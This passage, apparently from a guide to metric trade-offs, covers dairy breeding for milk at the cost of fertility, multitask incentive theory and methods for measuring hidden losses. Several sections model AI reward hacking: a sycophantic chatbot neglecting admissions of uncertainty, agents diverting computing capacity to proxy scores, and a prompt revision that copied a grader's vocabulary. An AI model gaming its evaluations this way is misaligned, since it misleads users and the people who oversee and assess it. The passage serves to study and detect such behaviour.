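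The limit also depends on how much information the software receives. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes an extension to compressed images, in which the number of bits is a third quantity. Sending more bits can make an image both more accurate and more natural, which shifts the frontier.

### Correlated response in animal breeding

Two quantities can also be coupled because the same parameters determine both. In animals, those parameters are genes. A breeder who chooses parents for one trait also changes the frequency of every gene variant that affects it, and some of those variants affect other traits. The expected change in an unselected trait Y, per generation of selection on trait X, is the *correlated response*:

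CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r_A × σ_Y

- i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average in trait X. Keeping the best 38% of animals gives an i of about 1.
- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from inherited differences.
- r_A is the genetic correlation, which measures how far the inherited influences on the two traits go together.
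- σ_Y is the standard deviation of trait Y among the animals.

VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, supply figures for American Holsteins, the main dairy breed. Trait X is milk yield, with a heritability of 0.264. Trait Y is days open, the time from calving until the cow conceives again, with a heritability of 0.037. The genetic correlation is 0.38, and the standard deviation of a closely related measure of fertility is 75 days. With i = 1,

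CR = 1 × 0.514 × 0.192 × 0.38 × 75 = 2.8 days

Each generation would therefore take almost three days longer to conceive. Pregnancy rate is the share of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day cycle. VanRaden and colleagues equate four extra days with a drop of one percentage point in that rate, so it would fall by about 0.7 points.

This would barely show in ordinary farm records. Across individual cows, the correlation between milk yield and days open was only 0.11, because days open depend mostly on management, season and luck. These largely average out over a whole generation, while the genetic change accumulates. The low heritability of days open, 0.037, doesn't limit the harm to fertility much either. The formula uses its square root, 0.19, and days open vary so widely that even the small inherited part has a standard deviation of 14 days.

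### Milk and fertility in Holsteins

For decades, American breeders selected dairy cattle for milk yield but not for fertility. *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle* (Guinan, 2021) reports that the national selection index of 1971 gave milk yield 52% of the weight and fertility none. Between 1964 and 2004, annual yield per Holstein rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. Over the same period, the time cows needed to conceive increased by about 30 days.

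At 2.8 days per generation, that would take about 11 generations, more than cattle breeders usually get through in 40 years. But the example assumes breeders judged each animal by its own milk record. In practice, they chose bulls by the records of many daughters, which let them identify the best genes more accurately and sped up both the gain and the loss.

The two trends alone don't prove that selection for milk caused the decline, because feeding, housing and herd management changed over the same years. The best evidence comes from the University of Minnesota, which has bred one line of Holsteins without selection since 1964 and selected another for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trends in both.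 The two lines lived under the same conditions, so changes in management can't explain the difference.

Ma and colleagues also compared the estimated effects of some 60,000 genetic markers on milk and on pregnancy rate, and found a correlation of −0.27. The correlation was −0.30 in regions that selection had changed and that contained known fertility genes, and −0.21 in changed regions without them. In some cases, a single variant probably affects both traits. In others, a variant that harms fertility may lie close to a useful milk variant on the same chromosome, so calves tend to inherit the two together. Breeders have a better chance of separating two neighboring variants than the effects of a single one, because chromosomes exchange segments between generations.

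The size of the coupling isn't settled. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites later American correlations of only −0.18 and −0.15 between protein yield and two measures of fertility. Even at 0.38, a breeder who knew every animal's genetic merit exactly could hold fertility constant and still get √(1 − 0.38²), or about 92%, of the gain in milk. In practice the breeder would have to give up more of that gain, because fertility is hard to measure. But including fertility in the index would probably have prevented much of the loss in fertility with only a modest reduction in the milk gain.

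Breeders first selected for fertility indirectly. In 1994, the United States introduced an evaluation for productive life, which is how long a cow stays in the milking herd. Infertile cows tend to leave early, so selecting for long lives also favored fertility. A direct evaluation, *daughter pregnancy rate*, was introduced in 2003 and entered the main national index the same year. It predicts how the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters will compare with the breed average. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Impact on U.S. Dairy* reports that the decline in fertility slowed after 1994 and began to reverse in the early 2000s.

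The cows' reproductive performance has since improved. In the 2011 edition of the council's *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs*, Holsteins averaged 409 days between calvings and needed about 2.5 inseminations per conception. In a later edition, they averaged 396 days and needed 2.0 inseminations.

Yields kept rising too. The council credits genetics with adding 117 pounds of fat and protein per cow in the 1990s, 103 pounds in the 2000s and 218 pounds in the 2010s. The smaller gain in the 2000s may be partly a result of selecting for fertility, though a single decade is weak evidence. The larger gain in the 2010s followed the introduction of DNA-based evaluations in 2009, which allowed breeders to choose young bulls before any of their daughters were producing milk. This eased the trade-off, since breeders could improve both yield and fertility faster than before.

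Better genes explain only part of the recovery. According to *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds*, cows' pregnancy rates rose more than their genetic merit for fertility did, partly because of management, including hormone programs that let farmers inseminate at a set time.

### When management looks like genetics

The fertility figures themselves had a flaw that the council corrected only in 2026. Farmers deliberately wait after a cow calves before inseminating her. As the council explains in *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026), the old evaluation assumed the same 50-day wait for every herd. When farmers chose to wait longer, their cows took longer to conceive, and the evaluation could attribute the delay to the cows' genes. The new version, in use since August 2026, estimates the waiting period separately for each herd and year, and for first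 and later lactations.

This and other corrections turned a genetic trend that had looked flat or even downward into a rising one. In *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026), the council says the change reflects more accurate measurement of genetic progress, not a sudden improvement in the animals' biology. Guinan's thesis, which used the old evaluations, found that the genetic merit of Holstein bulls for pregnancy rate fell by 13.55 percentage points between 1975 and 2008 and made only minor gains afterward. Those later gains were probably larger than they looked, and the last part of the decline may have been smaller. If comparisons of cows' actual fertility with their genetic merit also relied on the old figures, they gave management too much credit for the recovery.

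Part of the apparent loss of fertility in recent decades came from farmers' decisions about when to inseminate, but an analyst with only the old figures could have concluded that breeding for milk was still reducing fertility. The comparison within the Minnesota herd avoids this mistake for the earlier decline because both lines were managed the same way. Without such a comparison, an analyst can at least check whether the quantity thought to be traded off also worsened where nobody was trying to improve the metric. If it did, something else probably caused at least part of the loss.

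## Predicting where the pressure will push

An analyst who has found a coupled pair knows that improving the reported metric could worsen the unmeasured quantity. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on how the people or software under pressure respond. Economists modeled this response for employees in 1991, and computer scientists have since adapted the model to AI systems.

### A bonus for one of two tasks

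Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder, but critics expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests left out.

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the tests measure, and t₂ into thinking skills, which they don't. This effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). Teachers enjoy some of the work, so they do a certain amount of both without a bonus. If the school then pays α per unit of measured results, the teacher adds effort to each task until one more unit costs exactly what it pays:

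∂C/∂t₁ = α and ∂C/∂t₂ = 0

The effect on t₂ depends on C₁₂, which is how much an extra unit of effort on one task raises the cost of an extra unit on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*. For example, a teacher who has drilled arithmetic all afternoon has less energy for a class discussion. When tasks are substitutes, each extra unit of t₁ lowers t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of an extra unit of t₂ rises as t₂ increases.

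Suppose the ratio is 0.5 and, without a bonus, the teacher spends four hours a day on basic skills and four on thinking skills. A bonus that raises the time on basic skills to six hours lowers the time on thinking skills to three. (The cost function ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂) gives these figures, with α = 1.5.) Supporters and critics are both right, since the teacher works nine hours instead of eight but the students get less practice in thinking.

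The school's best bonus takes this loss into account:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each kind of effort. The numerator is the value of the basic skills gained minus the value of the thinking skills lost. The denominator reduces the bonus when teachers dislike risk (r) and test scores are noisy (σ²). If the exchange rate is 0.5 and a unit of thinking skills is worth more than twice a unit of basic skills, every positive bonus does harm.

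The effect is strongest when the worker cares only about total hours and not about how they are divided. Any bonus, however small, then moves all the effort to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this case to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can measure the delay but not the contractor's attention to detail. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check quality, often do reward finishing on time.

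### When the tasks help each other

If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are *complements*, and the result reverses. Students who read fluently are easier to lead in a discussion, so time spent on reading could make the next hour on thinking skills less tiring. If the exchange rate has the same size but the opposite sign, the bonus that raises basic skills from four hours to six also raises thinking skills from four hours to five. This makes rewarding the measured task a better idea than if the tasks were unrelated.

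*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) applies the same definitions to AI. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers it.

Whether a bonus for one task raises or lowers effort on another depends only on whether doing more of the first makes the second easier or harder for the worker. How the employer values the two tasks together doesn't matter. Even if an employer thinks a closed file is worthless unless the reviewer has caught its errors, a bonus for closing files reduces the number of errors caught, because the two tasks compete for the reviewer's time.

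### A robot with part of the goal

The teacher had some interest in the unmeasured task, but the robot in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) has none. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

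The designers give the robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it is as high as the resources allow.

Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score. The world would therefore not yet be in its final state.

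Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad, since the minimum may be harmless.

### Four attributes and two of them counted

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. The designers find A and B easiest to measure, so they use A + B as the proxy.

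Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with A and B at 3 and C and D at 5:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | Total | Lost from C + D per extra point of proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | – |

At the start, the squares add up to only 68, which leaves room to raise A and B to 5 without lowering C and D. This brings total utility to 20, its maximum. After that, A and B can rise only if C and D fall, and the loss per point gained, A/C, keeps growing. By the time the proxy reaches 14, total utility is back where it started. The last 0.14-point gain in the proxy lowers total utility by almost 1.9 points. Someone who saw only the proxy would see it improve throughout.

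In the table, the system uses up its slack first, but the basic model doesn't require this. The robot could instead go from the first row to the last in a straight line, lowering C and D steadily. The total would then fall from the first step. When the proxy reached 10, the total would be about 15 instead of 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later restrict the robot to "efficient" changes, which lower an omitted attribute only when the proxy can't otherwise rise as far. This rules out the straight line. Real organizations are often less efficient. A reviewer who is offered a bonus for closed files can start hurrying today, but may have no authority to change how missing documents are handled. The employer then loses quality while there is still plenty of room to close more files without losing it.

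A loss in C and D also doesn't always lower the total. If the system had started on the frontier with A and B at 3 and C and D at 6.4, the total would have been 18.8. Moving to 5 each would have taken 2.8 points from C and D but added 4 to A and B. The paper defines an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s, so resources add the most utility when spent on the scarcest attribute. Pressure on A and B therefore raises the total only while they are scarcer than C and D, and lowers it after that.

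### How far the total can fall

In the example, the damage stops when C and D reach 0. Theorem 2 describes when it has no such limit. Choose any level of utility, u, however low. The theorem states that a robot that fully optimizes the proxy will end up at or below u if two conditions hold:

- The set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
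- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

The proof starts with all possible states that have utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. If the minimum is low enough, the robot can still raise the score from there by taking a little from an omitted attribute and adding to one the proxy includes. A robot that optimizes fully will therefore eventually exceed that state's score. No state with utility of at least u scores higher, so the robot must then be in a state with utility below u.

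Compactness is also necessary because, without it, a robot can maximize at least one proxy while utility keeps returning to u or above.

Diminishing returns are usually enough to satisfy the first condition. Proposition 1 of the paper requires U and C each to be a sum of separate terms for the attributes. It also requires that, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and eventually approaches zero, and that each extra unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

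Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their recommendation example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but the example can't show an unlimited loss. Squares grow again below zero, so lowering C from 0 to −1 would use resources instead of freeing them. The example better supports the smaller claim that the total can peak long before the proxy does.

### An agent that cares partly about the score

Most AI systems fall somewhere between the teacher and the robot. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to these systems. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward.

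In this model, a task has N qualities and the evaluation covers K of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, which for a language model is mostly computation. Each quality depends only on the effort the agent puts into it, with diminishing returns. People give quality i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each covered quality with a weight of rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

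λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a covered quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an uncovered one.

Here λ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the score drives the agent, as opposed to the goal its designers intended. It is unrelated to the arrival rate that λ often denotes.

Their Proposition 1 states that the agent puts less effort into every uncovered quality than would be best, and that the overall result is worse than the same budget could have produced. The agent multiplies the weight of each uncovered quality by 1 − λ and the weight of each covered quality by a larger factor. Since the budget is fixed, effort moves toward the covered qualities.

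The *distortion index* is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the weight people give it. Suppose a chatbot has 90 units of effort and λ is 0.5. People give equal weight to three qualities, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The chatbot then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights:

| Quality | Reward weight | Distortion index | Best effort | Actual effort |
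|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | 3 | 2.0 | 30 | 66 |
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 30 | 20 |
| Admitting uncertainty | not covered | 0.5 | 30 | 4 |

The overall value of the answers falls by 11%. The first row is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and Huang suggest that it arises when the people who rate answers have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake.

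They also claim that an index above 1 means the agent puts too much effort into a quality. The second row is a counterexample. The evaluation rewards accuracy more than people value it, yet the agent puts a third less effort into accuracy because the reward for pleasing the user is so much stronger. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others, and in this example the dividing line is about 1.35.

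The index has one advantage over the older theory, which is that AI developers can inspect the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and calculate how it responds to each quality, while an employer can't look inside a worker's head. The rest of the calculation is harder because developers have to ask experts or users for the true weights and estimate λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. The index is also the same for every uncovered quality, so it can't be used to predict which of them will suffer most. Wang and Huang propose experiments to test these predictions but didn't run any.

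### More tools, fewer checks

Wang and Huang argue that evaluation covers less and less as agents gain tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the right search results to its code. If a share p of all pairs interact, an agent with T tools has at least

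N = T + pT(T − 1)/2

qualities to check. This number grows with the square of T. If the developers' budget for evaluation grows more slowly, the share they cover falls toward zero.

For example, suppose one in five pairs of tools interacts and developers add one check for each tool. With 10 tools, they cover 10 of 19 qualities, or 53%. With 100 tools, they cover 100 of 1,090, or 9%.

Wang and Huang conclude from this that reward hacking worsens without limit, but shrinking coverage alone doesn't imply that. Suppose again that all qualities matter equally, that λ is 0.5 and that quality grows with the square root of effort. If the evaluation rewards each covered quality at its true weight, the agent falls 5% short of the best possible result with 10 tools and 3% short with 100. The shortfall shrinks because a score that covers a smaller share of the qualities influences a smaller share of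 the effort. But if developers keep the total reward as strong as before and concentrate it on the covered qualities, the shortfall grows from 10% with 10 tools to 46% with 100. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing how much pressure falls on the covered qualities as well as how many are uncovered.

A single overall grade that added up all the qualities with the right weights would give the agent no reason to shortchange any of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise points out that one score can rank answers perfectly for a particular task. Wang and Huang object that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. That is true, but the agent shortchanges qualities because the score omits or misjudges them.

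### Relaxing the assumptions

These predictions can hold even when total effort grows. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher works longer for the bonus and still spends less time on thinking skills. But a growing budget can hide the problem. The chatbot in the example spends under 5% of its effort on admitting uncertainty. If its budget grew from 90 units to 655, admitting uncertainty would get 30 units, as much as it should have had at the start. A developer tracking this quality would see steady improvement, even though the best use of 655 units would give it 218. So when the budget grows, the coupled quantity may not decline as predicted, but it will still fall short of what the system could achieve.

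Even if the limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example rose from 100 to 400, the robot would still reduce C and D to 0, although the total would end at 28.3, higher than before.

A more fragile assumption is that the agent can raise or lower each quality separately. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an uncovered quality can "free-ride" on effort spent on a covered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They expect this to weaken the distortion without removing it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proof of Theorem 1 depends on the robot gaining something by lowering an omitted attribute. If users left when the content became too repetitive, ad revenue would fall, so a robot that optimized only for revenue would keep some diversity, though possibly less than people wanted. Predicting even the direction of the change therefore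 requires evidence about how the two quantities affect each other in the specific system.

The models also assume that the agent responds to the score. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this assumption on 23 language models, with eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts promised payment for each correct answer, but this had no detectable effect on accuracy. The language models had room to improve, since on average they solved only 25% of the sudokus.

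That result isn't evidence against the theory, because the experiment varied the instructions and not the training. Training changes the model itself. Selection can push a metric even if the model doesn't respond to the incentive. A developer who generates twenty answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will favor whatever the score overrates. In both cases the pressure comes from the developer's procedure, and the model doesn't need to want a reward.

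### Different answers with the same score

Knowing which answers an evaluation can't distinguish helps predict which shortcut a system will take. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this idea the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. An evaluation compresses the many parts of human goals into a simple score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same grade. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training will tend to favor it. When developers repair the evaluation, the model adapts again, and it and the evaluation may end up with the same blind spots.

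Wahi reports that an automated system revised the instructions for a language model whose task was to find defects. A second model graded the explanations. One revision copied the grader's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The share of reported defects that were real didn't change, so this was neglect rather than a trade.

Compression doesn't always lead to reward hacking. If a score overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly and does no harm. Wahi shows with an exact calculation that the effect depends on which answers the score misjudges. A system chooses among five answers, and the average true quality of its choices starts at 0.31. When the score overrates two rare, poor answers, stronger optimization first raises the average to about 0.67, as the system moves from common bad answers to better ones,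 and then lowers it to 0.40, as the system concentrates on the overrated ones. When the score's largest error is on the most common answer, which is also the worst, average quality falls from the start.

Smaller scoring errors can also do damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if a model often gives a poor answer and the score rates it as mediocre, training can stall near that answer even though the best answer scores higher. By the same reasoning, scoring a mediocre answer too low may speed up training by driving the model away from it.

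### How hard the score pushes

Developers often limit how far training can move a model by charging a penalty for departing from its original behavior. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyze the best possible result of such training. The trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(score / penalty)

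Suppose the score overrates one answer by one point. With a penalty of 1, that answer becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to an answer that the score rates correctly. With a penalty of 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and with a penalty of 0.2, it is 148. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on a flawed score and training on the true goal grows exponentially with both the size of the error and the inverse of the penalty. An error that was harmless under light pressure can therefore dominate under heavy pressure, which is a reason not to rely on tests made early in training.

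*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes, when that goal carries too little information about what people want. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that acts at random is safe, one with the right limits on its abilities does something useful, and a sufficiently capable one causes a catastrophe. This is the same rise and fall as in the recommendation example, which did best at a proxy score of 10. The result depends on the pessimistic assumption that competently pursuing an unrelated goal would leave people far worse off than doing nothing useful.

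Behavior may also change abruptly as the weight on the score rises. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent values its firm's profits but also a proxy score, such as a test result it can achieve without solving the underlying problem, and can divert capacity from useful work to raise that score. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely it is that a shared loss will destroy part of everyone's output.

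In Wang and Huang's chatbot, any weight on the score distorts the division of effort. In Pinter's model, an agent can have a flawed goal without acting on it. A small weight may change nothing, because the agent would lose more in profit from the first unit of diverted capacity than it would gain in score. As long as the weight on the proxy is at most 0.020 in the numerical example, diverting nothing is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent has a reason to change its behavior.

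At a weight of 0.023, there are three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. If agents expect others to divert a lot, they also expect a common loss, which makes honest profits less attractive. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion equilibrium remains. A developer who raised the weight gradually might see little diversion at each step until one small increase in the weight caused a very large increase in diversion.

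Falling wages partly counteract this. When agents divert capacity, firms want fewer workers at the current wage. The number of workers is fixed in the model, so wages fall until firms hire them all, and cheaper labor makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Pinter chose the numbers above to illustrate the mechanism, not to match any real economy. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central estimates led to a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion.

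## Testing whether a gain was bought or earned

A model can predict that a coupled quantity will fall, but only measurement can establish that it did. As long as the old system still runs, an analyst can also find out how much of a reported gain came from movement along the frontier. The test has four steps:

1. Find the control that moves the reported metric, such as a time limit, a threshold or the number of training steps. Run the old system at several settings of that control and record both quantities at each one. This is a *sweep*.
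2. Plot the pairs and drop any setting that another setting beats on both quantities. The remaining points trace the old frontier.
3. Compare the new system with the old one at the same level of the reported metric, not at their default settings.
4. Split the change in the coupled quantity into the loss the old system would have suffered at that level and whatever remains.

### Splitting the reviewer's loss

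Suppose the employer in the queueing example asks for faster turnaround and also buys software that flags mismatched dates. The average time in the system falls from 24 minutes to 12, and the share of errors caught falls from 79.8% to 72.0%. An audit of both periods would find a loss of 7.8 percentage points, but it couldn't show whether the software helped.

A sweep of the old system can. Without the software, a reviewer who returned files in 12 minutes caught 69.9% of the errors. If Q(T) is the share caught at a turnaround of T minutes, then

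Q_new(12) − Q_old(24) = [Q_old(12) − Q_old(24)] + [Q_new(12) − Q_old(12)]

−7.8 = −9.9 + 2.1

The first bracket is movement along the frontier, and the second is a shift of the frontier. The software made the reviewer better at the job, but working faster reduced accuracy by almost five times as much as the software increased it.

The employer could also compare the systems at 24 minutes of checking. If the software makes each minute about 6% more productive, which fits the 72.0%, the new system would catch 81.7% there. The shift is then +1.9 points and the movement −9.7. Neither split is more correct, because the gap between the two frontiers varies along their length. Economists have the same problem when they measure productivity. As *Operational Research* (2023) explains, the Malmquist index averages the comparisons against the earlier and the later frontier. It divides growth into technological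 change (a shift of the frontier) and efficiency change (a change in slack).

A sweep records what the old system did, which may be less than it could have done. If the employer had also tidied up the documents that month, some of the 2.1 points would have come from using up this slack. That part of the gain wouldn't have lowered accuracy, but the employer couldn't repeat it once the slack was gone.

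The new system needs a sweep as well, because two frontiers can cross. Different software might take a minute per file to read but make the remaining minutes more productive, so that the share caught is 1 − exp(−(s − 1)/4). It would raise the share from 79.8% to 82.6% at a turnaround of 24 minutes, but lower it from 55.1% to 52.8% at 6 minutes.

### Choosing the settings

The old system should be run at the new system's turnaround, or very close to it. An employer who had tried only the paces of 8 and 4 minutes per file would have points at 24 and 6 minutes of turnaround. A straight line between them passes through 63.3% at 12 minutes, which would make the shift look like 8.7 points instead of 2.1. The line overstates the improvement because the true frontier lies above it. Noise can also distort the frontier, since it will make some points look better than they are. Measuring the best-looking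 points again on fresh cases helps correct this.

Psychologists have long used sweeps, because people make more mistakes when they answer faster. In one experiment in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. When they faced a heavy penalty for taking longer than 1.4 seconds, their median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and their accuracy fell from 86.8% to 77.8%. If these figures had come from two different groups, nobody could tell from them whether the second group was less able or just in more of a hurry.

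*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes how to separate bought gains from earned ones by measuring accuracy at several time limits. Heitz and Engle tested people with high and low working memory at limits from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On the harder trials, both groups were near chance when they answered very fast and about equally accurate when they had enough time, but the high-memory group's accuracy rose faster in between. A test with one generous time limit would have found no difference. Heitz notes that three limits are enough to fit a curve and that five to eight are common. The limits should cover a wider range of speeds than people choose when unhurried, and should come in random order so that practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the limit.

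Ordinary records can't replace a sweep. A reviewer spends longer on some files than on others, and the slow files are often the hard ones. The records may then show a lower catch rate on files that took longer, even if more time would have helped with every file. In Heitz's simulated data, accuracy always rose as the time limit was relaxed, but within a single limit it could rise, fall or stay level with response time, depending on whether mistakes were faster or slower than correct answers. (Comparing different companies' language models has a similar weakness, since they differ in much more than one control.)

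### Measuring a quantity that has no instrument

All of this assumes that the employer can measure the share of errors caught, but nobody reopens closed files. The most direct solution is to have an expert recheck a random sample of files from both systems without knowing which system handled each one.

People who suspect a problem tend to pick difficult cases, which helps them find mistakes but makes it hard to estimate how common those mistakes are. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested an automatic scorer that flags invented facts in language models' answers. For one type of prompt, a separate AI rater agreed with 67% of the flags in a sample weighted toward hard cases and 96% in a balanced sample.

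A simple random sample may contain too few of the cases where the loss occurs. The reviewer who gives up on long files after 25 minutes does so on only one file in ten, so a sample of 50 would include about five of them. The employer could instead recheck 25 long files and 25 short ones, then give the long files a tenth of the weight in the average.

Waiting for errors to surface takes less labor but many more files. By the sample-size formula given below, rechecking about 470 files from each system would usually be enough to detect the fall from 79.8% to 72.0%. If every file contains one error and a tenth of the missed errors surface within a month, the employer would have to detect a rise from 2.0% of files to 2.8%, which would take about 6,100 files from each system. Both sets also need the same length of follow-up, or the older files will look worse because their errors have had longer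 to surface.

When several changes happen together, an analyst can remove them one at a time. For the reviewer, that means testing the faster pace without the software, as the sweep did, and then the software at the old pace. Changes can strengthen or weaken each other's effects, so with two changes it is best to test all four combinations.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) combines several of these methods to test ways of making language models cheaper to run. The original model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and each modified version answered them once. A different AI model rated every answer from 1 to 7 without being told which version wrote it. A modified version's score was its rating minus the average of the original's two ratings.

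Kaplan also included comparisons with known results. There should be no average difference between the original's two sets of answers, or between the original's answers and those from a method that provably leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. Two other versions had lost quality in earlier tests, and the judge detected both losses. During development, the comparison with the distribution-preserving method revealed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

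Comparing a result with a known value can also show that an instrument measures the wrong thing. *Bad benchmarks and evals* by Luu discusses a popular table that lists the delay for reading from a random place in a computer's memory as 20 nanoseconds. A friend of Luu's expected about 100, so the friend looked at the benchmark's code. The reads overlapped, which made the average time per read much shorter than the delay for a single read.

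### When each system has its own set of cases

Some qualities are meaningful only for cases that a system solves. A program's speed, for example, matters only if its result is correct, so researchers usually measure speed only on programs that pass their tests. Averaging over only the solved cases can show a loss in quality where none occurred. Suppose the old system solves 60 easy cases with an average quality of 90. The new one solves the same cases equally well, plus 20 hard ones with an average quality of 70. Its overall average is 85, although it did no worse than the old system on any case.

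Selection can also create an apparent gain. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 reported problems in open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 133 of them and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 108. Across all the problems each model fixed, median memory use during the tests was 218 mebibytes for Opus and 243 for Sonnet, an apparent saving of about 10%. But on the 71 problems that both models fixed, Opus's solutions typically used 4.5 mebibytes more than Sonnet's. The apparent saving came from differences in which problems each model fixed. Most of the shared problems concerned Django, a framework for building websites, while half of those that only Opus fixed concerned SymPy, a mathematics library.

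Matching the cases removes this error, but it also discards the 62 problems that only Opus fixed, which are the ones that raised its score. Its solutions to those problems could be better or worse than its other solutions. An evaluator can compare them with the human-written fix that exists for every problem, or ask experts to review them separately.

Matching also leaves fewer cases to compare. For one code-quality checker, the two Claude models had identical results on 66 of the 71 shared problems. Even if the other five had all favored the same model, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Sun and colleagues rightly note that their result doesn't show that the models are equal.

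### How many cases a small loss takes

Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 77%, and an evaluator tests each version on its own random set of 500 questions. The difference between the two measured shares has a standard error of 2.6 points, nearly as large as the loss. The evaluator has only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant fall. About one time in eight, the new version will score at least as high as the old one.

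The number of questions needed for each version is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares. The value of z_α/2 is 1.96 if the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.84 for *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size. The result is

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

Halving the loss roughly quadruples the number.

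The evaluator can do much better by giving both versions the same questions. Most questions are easy or hard for both, and in a paired comparison this shared difficulty cancels out. If a share *w* of the answers gets worse and a share *b* gets better, the number of questions is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [w + b − (w − b)²] / (w − b)²

If answers get worse on 5.5% of questions and better on 2.5%, the loss is still three points, but detecting it takes only about 690 questions. The size of this reduction depends on how often the versions disagree. If 16.5% got worse and 13.5% got better, detecting the same loss would take about 2,600 questions.

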